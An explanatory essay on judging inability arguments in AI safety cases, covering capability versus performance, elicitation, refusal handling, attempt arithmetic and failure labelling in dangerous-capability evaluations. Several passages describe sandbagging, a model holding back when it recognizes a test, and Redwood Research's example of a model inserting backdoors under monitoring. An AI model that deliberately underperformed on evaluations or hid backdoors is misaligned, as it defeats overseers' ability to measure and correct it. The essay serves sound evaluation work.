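# Telling missing capability apart from performance failure when judging AI safety cases

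## What a failed test can mean

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers now write safety cases for their most advanced models. These may include an inability argument, which is an argument that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. The evidence is usually a set of tests that the system failed, but a system can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability.

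Suppose an evaluator tests whether an AI agent can break into a deliberately vulnerable server and read a secret string, which proves that it got in. The agent consists of a language model and the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and handles its answers, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The evaluator runs the task ten times, and the agent fails every time. At least six causes could explain this result.

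| Cause | What happened in the ten runs | Would more identical runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model could not find or exploit the flaw. | No. It would go on failing. |
| Slip | The model has the ability, but made an error each time, such as mistyping an address. | Yes. A success would probably turn up. |
| Under-elicitation | The prompt left out a tool that the model needed, or the budget ran out after thirty commands. | Rarely. Every run has the same handicap. |
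| Refusal or block | The model declined to attack a server, or a safety filter cut off its output. | Sometimes. Refusals can vary between runs, but a filter may stop them all. |
| Sandbagging | The model underperformed deliberately. | Probably not, if it does so consistently. |
| Broken test | The server was down, or the scoring script rejected the correct string. | No. Even a perfect agent would fail. |

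A system that nearly always succeeds is very unlikely to slip ten times in a row, but one that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail ten times running about 35% of the time. Ten failures can also have a mix of causes, such as six refusals, three slips and a server crash. The score is the same as if the system lacked the ability, but only missing ability supports an inability argument.

### Capability, performance and propensity

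Four terms help distinguish these causes. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. Performance is what the system did on the attempts the evaluator observed. Propensity is how strongly a system tends to behave in a certain way when it is able to. Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance through prompting, tools, more attempts or training. The ten failures are facts about performance. A refusal is evidence about propensity, and a prompt that leaves out a tool is a fault in the elicitation.

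The definition of capability depends on the "stated set of conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what these should cover: how the evaluator reaches the model, its settings, its tools, its budget of tokens or queries and, where it matters, the hardware. An evaluator also has to say which system the claim is about. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat the prompt, the sampling method and any filters as background conditions. If a perfect filter caught every harmful output, they argue, the model and filter together would lack the harmful ability, but the model alone would still have it. The difference would matter a great deal if someone stole the model, because the thief would not have the filter.

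Evaluators must also choose how often a system must succeed before it counts as capable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. For some tasks that probability is negligible. For "feasible" tasks it exceeds zero by a set margin, enough to rule out lucky guesses and to make a solution reliable within a finite computing budget. Results are erratic for tasks in between, and breaking into the server may well be one of these for an agent that succeeds one time in ten. The required success rate should probably be low for harmful capabilities. Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which a model produces something like hate speech may be cause for concern.

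### From grammar to machines

The classic argument that behavior can understate ability comes from linguistics. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Fluent speakers make false starts, break rules and change plan in mid-sentence, because memory, attention and error also affect what they say. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker without those limits. A linguist therefore has to infer the rules a speaker has mastered from imperfect speech, in much the same way that an evaluator has to infer what a model can do from a log of failed runs.

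*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, using examples from infants and chimpanzees. Babies who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Since he failed even when he didn't need to speak, a real lack of ability became more likely.

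Firestone found both patterns in image recognition. Some networks that had to pick from a fixed list of labels confidently labeled meaningless noise as a "crossword puzzle" or a "bagel", which looks like a bizarre failure of vision. But people made to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Another failure was more persistent. Nine networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different, though they easily learned other relations, such as whether two objects touch. Firestone judged this to be a deep difference between the networks and people.

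Firestone suggests making unfair comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or fitting the task to each. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system is dangerous mostly needs the last, because testing a machine under human limits reveals little about what it could do without them.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes several ways a language model's performance can fall short of its competence. One is that a test may accidentally require an extra skill. An experimenter can test a model's grasp of grammar by asking it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Models often score higher when their probabilities are compared, because the question also tests the separate skill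 of judging grammar. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) argues that such extra demands hinder less capable models more, much as they do younger children. If so, a poor score from a small model may be especially misleading.

A model can also fail because its computing budget is too small. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it when it is allowed to write a longer chain of reasoning. Interference inside the model can cause failure too. A small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) had already formed a general method, but it still did badly on new problems because memorized answers got in the way until later training removed them. In that case, no better prompt was available. A model's competence, meaning what it could do under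 ideal conditions, can therefore exceed its capability under the conditions that a safety case states.

### Two accounts of "cannot"

Philosophers have long tried to analyze ability in terms of trying. On this account, a person can swim when she would swim if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt the account to machine learning. They hold that a model has a capability when, under at least one set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

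They say a model "tries" to do a task when being directed at that task is the best explanation of its output, which does not require the model to have intentions. Their behavioral test is that the output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that does not. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and writing "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the model is told to output 57 whatever the question is, and is then asked for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would stay at 57 if the numbers changed, so the model was not trying to add.

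An evaluation on this account runs as follows. The evaluator writes many test questions, puts them to the model under several sets of conditions, and uses a test of trying chosen in advance to throw out every output that was not an attempt. What remains are the genuine attempts. Write B for a set of background conditions and r for the success rate that counts as reliable. Then, roughly:

- The model is able if, for some B, P(success | attempt, B) ≥ r.
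- The model is not able if, for every B, P(success | attempt, B) < r.

The calculation excludes refusals because a refusal is not an attempt. This fits Harding and Sharadin's view that safety training usually makes harmful attempts rarer but leaves the model about as likely to succeed when it makes one, which is why a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behavior back. They admit that if training were so effective that no prompt could produce an attempt, we would want to say the ability was gone, yet their account might still credit the model with it. For a safety case, this error is at least on the cautious side.

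Sandbagging is a harder case for the behavioral test. A model that always returns the correct sum plus one would pass both parts of the test, because its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. It would then count as trying to add and failing, even though "add, then add one" explains its answers better. Harding and Sharadin do not claim that their test is the only one, and they accept that an evaluator may have to look inside the model to determine what its output was directed at.

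Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, start from a different comparison. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one finds out how hard. Capabilities, on this dispositional account, are properties of the same kind, and the thing to measure is a curve:

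p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behavior of interest, such as breaking into the server, π stands for features of the situation, and θ stands for the hidden properties of the system. A capability is how the probability of v changes as the demands of the task rise. For a cyberattack, these demands might include the number of steps in the exploit, the novelty of the vulnerability and the specialist knowledge required. A propensity is how the probability of v changes with incentives, such as a user's justification for a request or signs that someone is watching.

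Ten failures on one task give a single point on that curve. Suppose the same agent breaks into servers nine times in ten when the flaw takes one step to exploit, half the time when it takes two, and never when it takes three. If the failed task needed four steps, this pattern explains the ten failures, and "cannot" means that the task needs more steps than the agent can complete. Voudouris and colleagues also see this as a way to judge tasks that are too dangerous to run. An evaluator can measure performance on harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolate, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it.

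This requires knowledge that the field mostly lacks. Voudouris and colleagues say that no mature theory explains what makes a task hard for an AI system. The evaluator also has to measure difficulty independently of the results, since otherwise "hard" means "whatever the system failed". A model that held back only on the harder tasks would also show performance falling as difficulty rises, so the evaluator has to rule out sandbagging here too.

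Evidence of inability is a pattern of genuine attempts that keep failing across a wide range of conditions on the conditional account, and a decline in performance as measured demands rise on the dispositional account. Ten identical failed runs of one task would not prove inability on either account. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, and the most convincing record would probably be a graded series of tasks with a serious effort at elicitation on each.

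### Why a success weighs more than a failure

An evaluator can show that a system is able to do something by finding one set of conditions under which it does, but showing that it can't means ruling out success under every set of conditions the claim covers, including ones nobody tried. A success is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability. Suppose a system with the ability succeeds on half its attempts, and a system without it succeeds by a lucky guess once in a thousand. The able system is then 500 times as likely to succeed on a given attempt, but the other is only about twice as likely to fail. These figures assume that the test works. If the scoring script rejects the correct string, both systems always fail, so even ten failures don't help the evaluator distinguish them.

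The success has to be genuine. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks its words at random. Given enough time it would produce any answer, but nobody would credit it with knowing anything. Real models can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorized a dataset meant to test causal reasoning, and that an older model, BERT, did well on logic questions by relying on shortcuts such as overlapping words. In the security task, a long random string makes a lucky guess nearly impossible, but the model might have seen a published solution. Whether that matters depends on the threat. Recalling a known attack does not show that a model can find new ones, but it may be all an attacker needs.

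Excusing every failure would be just as wrong. A reviewer can always blame a poor prompt or a slip by the model, and if those excuses are always good enough, no result could count against ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have mental states, offers a reasonable rule: after a failure, one may go on crediting a model with a capability only if something else plausibly explains the failure better than the capability's absence does. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" meets this standard, because a language model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters.

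Other excuses are harder to judge. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which the model must continue a pattern of letters. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, which one group of researchers took as a sign that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. This excuse is useful because it can be tested. If it is right, most of the failures should disappear when the model has an interpreter. "The prompt was bad" also becomes testable once someone says what a better prompt would contain. If the security agent then gets that prompt, along with a larger budget and a server known to work, and still never breaks in, the excuse has failed, as the vocal-tract explanation did for Nim,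 and the case for missing ability is stronger than it was after the first ten runs.

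## Write the inability claim so that a test could refute it

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a claim in a safety case. This claim is too vague for any test to refute. Suppose the security agent that failed ten times breaks in on its fortieth attempt. Someone defending the claim could reply that no attacker would try forty times, that the evaluator gave the agent unusually good tools, or that one success in forty does not amount to an ability. A critic could explain away the thirty-nine failures just as easily. The evaluator can prevent this by deciding before the test how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide, and what success rate counts as an ability. The right choices depend on what the claim is for.

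### Inability among the four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe into four kinds, which it illustrates with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. In a control argument, the robber could steal it but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able to steal it but is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe, much as a regulator might one day rely on a credible AI advisor.

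An inability claim has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a system that could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A developer therefore can't count safeguards as evidence of inability. If a filter cut off the security agent's output, the failed run supports a control argument, and if the agent refused, the run supports a trustworthiness argument.

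Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but they doubt that inability arguments will work for much more powerful systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. They expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then control, then trustworthiness and finally deference. Some of that shift has happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but that is one of eight claims in its main argument about misaligned models. Others concern how the models are likely to behave and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

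Inability claims still matter in such mixed arguments. A control argument, for instance, includes the claim that neither the system nor its users can get around the restrictions. The wording of "cannot" therefore matters even to developers who stopped claiming total inability long ago.

### The cyber template, from total risk to test scores

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public model of an inability argument, applied to cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which helped to write it, says in *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* that people implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. The template begins with a broad claim about risk and breaks it down until test results can support each part. At several steps between the test results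 and the broad claim, the argument moves from what the system did not do to what it cannot do.

**Total risk.** The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and the template covers the part about cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues divide these into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't thought of, so for novel attacks the developer monitors how people use the system, revises the safety case if a new attack appears, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. The argument infers that the system poses no risk of a novel attack from the fact that monitors did not find one. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could occur before monitoring detects it, that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down, and that nobody can effectively recall an open-source model.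 This branch arguably belongs in a control argument, since it depends on the developer's ability to intervene.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each consisting of an actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with at most $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The risk is "uplift", meaning that the system raises the analyst to the level of a more skilled attacker, such as someone with one to three years of cybersecurity experience. If experts identify no other dangerous route, the developer concludes that none exists, although some methods of attack may be secret for reasons of national security.

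Goemans and colleagues don't ask developers to test every scenario. They ask them to test at least the ones that require the least sophisticated capabilities, reasoning that a system incapable of these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This saves a great deal of work, but it depends on inferring that a system that failed at an easy attack cannot manage a harder one. That inference is sound only if attacks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, which is hard to check without the theory of difficulty that Voudouris and colleagues found missing. The Goemans template also measures uplift in skill but not in volume, so it could miss a system that lets an attacker try far more often without making anyone more skilled.

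**Proxy tasks.** Testing a system on a real power grid would be reckless, so the developer uses capture-the-flag challenges, such as the security agent's server task. Evaluators set the pass mark by estimating, ideally from experiments, how a non-expert and a more experienced attacker would score with only an internet search to help them. If the system does not solve the challenges, the developer infers that it cannot help to attack infrastructure. However, evaluators may have an incentive to choose challenges that the system does badly on, and scoring its ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them may miss what it can do when it combines the two.

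A proxy can mislead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Cooling Tower, a simulated attack focused on operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial equipment. Anthropic's model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation and failed to complete the attack, so the institute warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

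**Evaluations.** The developer next chooses how to run the tasks. The system can work alone or with hints from a human evaluator, or volunteers can attempt the tasks with its help. The choice matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model that does better than the attacker could by chatting with the model. The developer then infers from failure in the chosen setups that the system cannot succeed in any setup that matters.

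**Evidence that the evaluations were sufficient.** The system might end up scoring no higher than the experienced attacker's baseline. To show that it cannot score higher, the developer has reviewers look for errors in the test and argues that elicitation was adequate. Goemans and colleagues divide inadequate elicitation into "prosaic" under-elicitation, where the evaluators did not try hard enough, and sandbagging. They assume, without giving evidence, that these are all the key sources. The argument has no separate branch for slips and refusals, so an evaluator would have to treat them as signs of poor elicitation or risk missing them.

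The template is better than the informal reasoning it replaces because it states most of these jumps as separate claims that a reviewer can challenge. But the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that its claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also criticize work of this kind for treating a system as safe because its developer could not find a problem. They note that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that passing tests is only part of the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a published case, which relied almost entirely on behavioral tests without arguing that such tests suffice. More careful wording won't answer these objections, but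 it will show which failures the argument depends on.

### An evaluation as an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a definition that makes the leap from "did not" to "cannot" easier to check. A capability evaluation, on this definition, produces a number that is an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. If R is the score in deployment and C is the number from the evaluation, the evaluator is claiming that

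R ≤ C

One reliable observation of R above C would refute the claim. An average test score doesn't establish C as an upper bound on R, because a system may do much better in deployment than its test average.

The evaluator gets to C in four steps. In Redwood Research's example, a model might insert backdoors, or hidden security flaws, into its developer's code. The researchers first choose a measure of risk proportional to the number of backdoors the model inserts over a deployment. Second, they construct programming problems as a proxy task. Third, a red team, playing the attacker, prompts the model to carry out promising attacks. Fourth, the researchers use statistics and game theory to conservatively estimate how many backdoors the model might insert in a real deployment. The model is monitored in this example, so the resulting bound would support a control argument. An inability argument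 would need a bound for a deployment without the monitoring.

The bound has to cover two dangers. One is that someone gets more out of the model than the evaluators did, by giving it better tools or training it further. Redwood Research calls covering this danger human-bounding elicitation. Suppose the likely attackers are lone terrorists and the red team consists of 100 full-time contractors. The red team probably has more people and more skill, so its best result is a reasonable upper bound on what the terrorists could achieve. The red team couldn't match the whole open-source community, but it can at least use the same published techniques as the terrorists.

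The other danger is that, even without a skilled attacker, inputs during deployment might unlock dangerous behavior that never appeared in the test. For example, a model might hold back when it recognizes an evaluation but not when it sees signs that the situation is real. Generalization-bounding elicitation covers this danger. It requires a stand-in for the model that is at least as dangerous as the model could be in deployment. Developers usually create the stand-in by prompting a helpful-only model, one trained to comply with requests without the usual training to refuse, or by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task, though fine-tuning removes underperformance only under certain conditions.

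Even a large red team could fail to cover the second danger if the model held back from the red team too. The bound could also be misleading with a perfectly cooperative model if the red team were less inventive than real attackers, so an evaluator has to argue for each bound separately. Both arguments are easier when the model and its environment stay fixed, so Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation for each. That only works if the model's weights, the numbers that define it, are secure, because a developer can't withdraw a model that someone has already copied.

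### The parts of a testable claim

To make "the model cannot do X" testable, an evaluator has to specify the actor, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts, whether the actor can recognize a success, the required success rate, and the period for which the claim is valid.

The threat actor determines how good the tools and how large the budget must be. Goemans and colleagues define prosaic under-elicitation as effort that falls short of what the threat actor could foreseeably achieve, so the same test may be thorough enough for the analyst with $1,000 but inadequate for a well-resourced state, which they describe as spending between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation. The EU's code of practice for AI similarly requires developers who sign it to match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's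 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

An inability claim also needs to state its budget as a number. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed another simulation, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, and the institute expected further gains with more tokens. A failure under those conditions would therefore support at most the claim that a model cannot complete the attack within 100 million tokens.

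How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the target. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, call an environment stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier actions, as a login page does when it locks an account after several failures. It is non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or use many identical copies, as when someone studies a program on their own computer. For stateful environments, where the attacker has one chance, they use pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. For non-stateful ones, they use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the evaluations they surveyed that used repeated attempts, k ranged from 3 to 30, so two developers who both report that a model "failed" could have given it very different numbers of attempts.

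Extra attempts are much more useful to an attacker who can tell which one worked. In cybersecurity, success is usually obvious because the attacker gains access or obtains a secret. A novice who gets a hundred recipes for a chemical, one of them correct, may have no safe way to find out which. Wei and colleagues let a fairly small open model use feedback on its attempts at puzzles from a high-school hacking competition. On average, it solved 58% of them in a single attempt. They improved its performance by more than 40% with less than $36 of extra computing power and no help from a stronger model or a human expert. Letting the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure worked better than repeating the attempt, so even pass@k can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

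The required success rate should refer to the attacker's whole campaign, because a tiny chance per attempt can add up to near certainty. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates of risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. In its simplest form:

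expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Across the researchers' nine scenarios, AI increased the estimated risk through all four factors, and none was dominant. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, but the four-factor structure shows why a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, May 2026) reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, about a month after the original launch. The claim "Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have been out of date within weeks unless it specified the version. The same problem arises before release, because a model keeps changing during training.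 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Harm can also outlast the period of the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional robot maker that uses an AI agent to write code. Two of the problems it discusses are code that is already in the company's products when someone discovers a fault, and capabilities that grow during the period. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to cover some of this growth. If a system fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task, a modest improvement in tools is less likely to make it dangerous.

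### One agent, two targets

Suppose a developer wants to claim that "the agent cannot take over a company's file server", but the agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $2. The attacker is the analyst with $1,000. One company built its own server, which permanently blocks the attacker after one failed attack. Another runs a commercial product that anyone can download and practice on at home.

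| Part of the claim | Custom server | Commercial server |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Technical non-expert | Technical non-expert |
| Tools | The agent, with a terminal and internet access | The agent, with a terminal and internet access |
| Budget | $1,000 and three weeks | $1,000 and three weeks |
| Attempts | 1 | 500, on a private copy |
| Can the attacker recognize a success? | Yes, but a failure ends the attack | Yes, and can reset the copy after a failure |
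| Required success rate | At least 10% over the campaign | At least 10% over the campaign |
| Period of validity | Three months, for this version of the agent | Three months, for this version of the agent |

The developer can now write the claim in full: "For the next three months, a technical non-expert with this version of the agent, a terminal, internet access, $1,000 and three weeks has less than a 10% chance of taking over the server." The 10% is only an example, and a reviewer would want a far lower figure if the target were a power grid.

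If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the custom server, k is 1 and the chance is 2%, so the claim is true. For the commercial server, k is 500 and the chance is over 99.99%, so the claim is false, even though the agent is equally unreliable in both cases. The attacker would find a working attack after 50 attempts on average, at a cost of $100, and could then use it on the company's real server. The claim would be true only if the agent's success rate were below about 0.02%, or one in 4,700 attempts.

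The formula's prediction depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. If a flaw is beyond the agent's ability, the five-hundredth attempt will fail like the first, and Wei and colleagues found that repeated attempts brought diminishing returns. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

The custom server's safety also depends on what happens after a failure. If being blocked by one company costs the attacker nothing, the analyst can move on to another company with a similar server. Let c be the chance that any one failure ends the whole campaign, for instance because the police identify the attacker. With unlimited targets, the chance of ever succeeding is

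p / (p + c(1 − p))

This agent succeeds in 2% of attempts. An attacker who keeps using it until they succeed or are exposed has a 2% chance of success if every failure exposes them, about 17% if one failure in ten does, and about 67% if one in a hundred does. The inability claim therefore includes the assumption that a single failure exposes the attacker, and the developer needs evidence for it. The number of attackers also matters, because if 100 people each made one attempt on a different company, two would succeed on average.

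Once the developer has fixed all this, a test can refute the claim. Suppose an evaluator runs the agent 100 times against the commercial server. If the claim were true, the agent would have only about a 2% chance of succeeding even once, so a single break-in would be strong evidence against the claim. A hundred failures would be much weaker evidence in its favor, since the agent with the 2% success rate would fail all 100 runs about 13% of the time.

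## Sort the failures by cause before counting them

A hundred failed break-ins would be even weaker evidence of inability if forty of them were refusals and ten happened while the server was down. To find out why each attempt failed, an evaluator has to read the transcripts, which record the prompt, the model's output, its commands and the replies it received. The evaluator then labels each failure by cause before calculating a score.

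### Seven labels

| Label | What the evaluator looks for | Treatment for an inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A complete, genuine attempt that a sound grader rejects | Count it as a failure. |
| Refusal | The model declines, or leaves out the part that matters | Rerun it on a helpful-only model, or count it as a success. |
| Safeguard block | A filter stops the prompt or the output, or passes the task to another model | Rerun it with the filter off, or count it as a success. |
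| Output cut off | The run reaches a limit before the model gives a final answer | Count it as a failure only if the run had the full budget stated in the claim. |
| Tool or environment fault | A crashed server, a missing package, a lost connection | Fix the fault and rerun. |
| Grader error | The grader rejects a correct answer | Correct the score. |
| Unsolvable task | A known solution fails, or the prompt omits something the test requires | Repair the task, or remove it for every system. |

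The order of the checks matters. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, record how each output ended before anyone judges whether it is correct, so a dispute about grading can't alter the record of the run. An evaluator can build on this in four steps:

1. Save the facts that need no judgment: why the output stopped, which model produced it, whether it contains a final answer, whether the software could read that answer, and any tool errors.
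2. Run a known solution through the same environment and grader. If it fails, the fault lies in the test.
3. Read the remaining transcripts for refusals, including helpful-looking answers that omit the dangerous step.
4. Check the grade on whatever is left. If the grade is right, label the failure a wrong answer.

"Wrong answer" comes last because it is the most direct evidence of inability. When a run has several problems, the evaluator can ask whether the model still got a fair attempt. An agent that lost its connection, reconnected and then chose the wrong exploit is labelled "wrong answer", while one that never reconnected is labelled "environment fault".

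### Checking the labels

Two people should label at least a sample of the failures separately. Their rate of agreement can look better than it is, because raters who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 80 of 100 failures "wrong answer" and 20 "refusal", and they agree on 84. They would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. That is too low to trust a score that depends on the number of refusals.

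OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a more thorough check for broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Five experienced engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own view before seeing any automated analysis. OpenAI escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review. Separately, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final judgment. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels.

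A language model can label far more transcripts than people can. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, gave a separate judge model each low-scoring attempt at a set of geometry and planning tasks, along with the prompt, the checking program's output and, where available, the model's reasoning. The judge chose one of five labels and rated its confidence. It also had a card for each task listing the requirements and tie-breaking rules. On one task, for example, many missing triangles counted as a failure to satisfy the overall constraints, while one or two mismatches counted as a near miss.

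This method makes counts comparable across models, but the labels can hide a distinction that a safety case needs. Vira and Harris put refusals and empty answers under one label, "Evasion/Forfeit". In one case, a model described a geometry problem as computationally infeasible and returned nothing. It may have refused to try, or it may have accurately reported that it couldn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.2 got a Python interpreter and web search, the label's share of its failures fell from 68% to 44%, which suggests that at least some of the evasions came from a lack of tools. The model that assigned the labels was also from the same family as GPT-5.2, one of the three models it judged, so an evaluator would want people to check a sample of its labels.

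Some failures stay ambiguous even after careful reading. A vague answer about a dangerous procedure may reflect ignorance or caution, and a deliberate error can look exactly like a real mistake. Evaluators should report these cases separately and calculate the score twice, once counting them as missing capability and once as performance failures.

### One hundred tasks, four scores

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40, refuses 20 and gets 35 wrong, and the other 5 tasks are broken. The developer has said in advance that it will claim the model lacks the capability only if the score is below 55%.

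| Treatment | Calculation | Score | Below 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything unsolved as a failure | 40 / 100 | 40% | Yes |
| Drop refused and broken tasks | 40 / 75 | 53% | Yes |
| Count refusals as successes | 60 / 100 | 60% | No |
| Count refusals and broken tasks as successes | 65 / 100 | 65% | No |

The model's behavior is the same in every row, and only the assumption about the 25 tasks it never fairly attempted changes. Using the raw score of 40% means assuming it would have failed them all. Dropping them means assuming it would have solved 53% of them, its rate on the other tasks. That estimate could be badly wrong, because the refused tasks are not a random sample. Safety training targets the most dangerous requests, and the model may be better or worse at those than at the rest.

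The 60% score accounts for refusals but still includes broken tasks as model failures, so even a perfect system could score only 95%.

An inability claim needs an upper bound, so the appropriate figure is 65%. It has a simple formula:

upper bound = 1 − (wrong answers / all tasks)

This evidence doesn't support the developer's claim, but it doesn't show that the model has the ability either. With a fair attempt at every task, the model could have scored anywhere from 40% to 65%. The evaluator can narrow that range by repairing the 5 broken tasks and giving the 20 refused ones to a helpful-only version of the model. If the model solves at least 15 of these 25 tasks, its score will reach 55%. If it solves 10, its score will be 50% and the developer can make its claim, subject to the usual doubts about slips and elicitation.

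### Two corrections for refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The company used four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, it counted refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound. The table also includes scores that leave out the refused questions, calculated from OpenAI's two scores for each test.

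| Test | Raw score | Refusals dropped | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | about 60% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | about 43% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | about 86% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | about 57% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The verdict changed on only one test, the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. Astra's scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The refusals include "safe completions", in which the model replies but doesn't fully answer. A reviewer who saw only the raw score would conclude that Astra fell well short of the experts, although it got only 6 questions wrong.

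ProtocolQA is the only test here that would support an inability claim. Astra stayed below the threshold even with every refusal counted as a success, so refusals can't explain the result. But the other three adjusted scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology.

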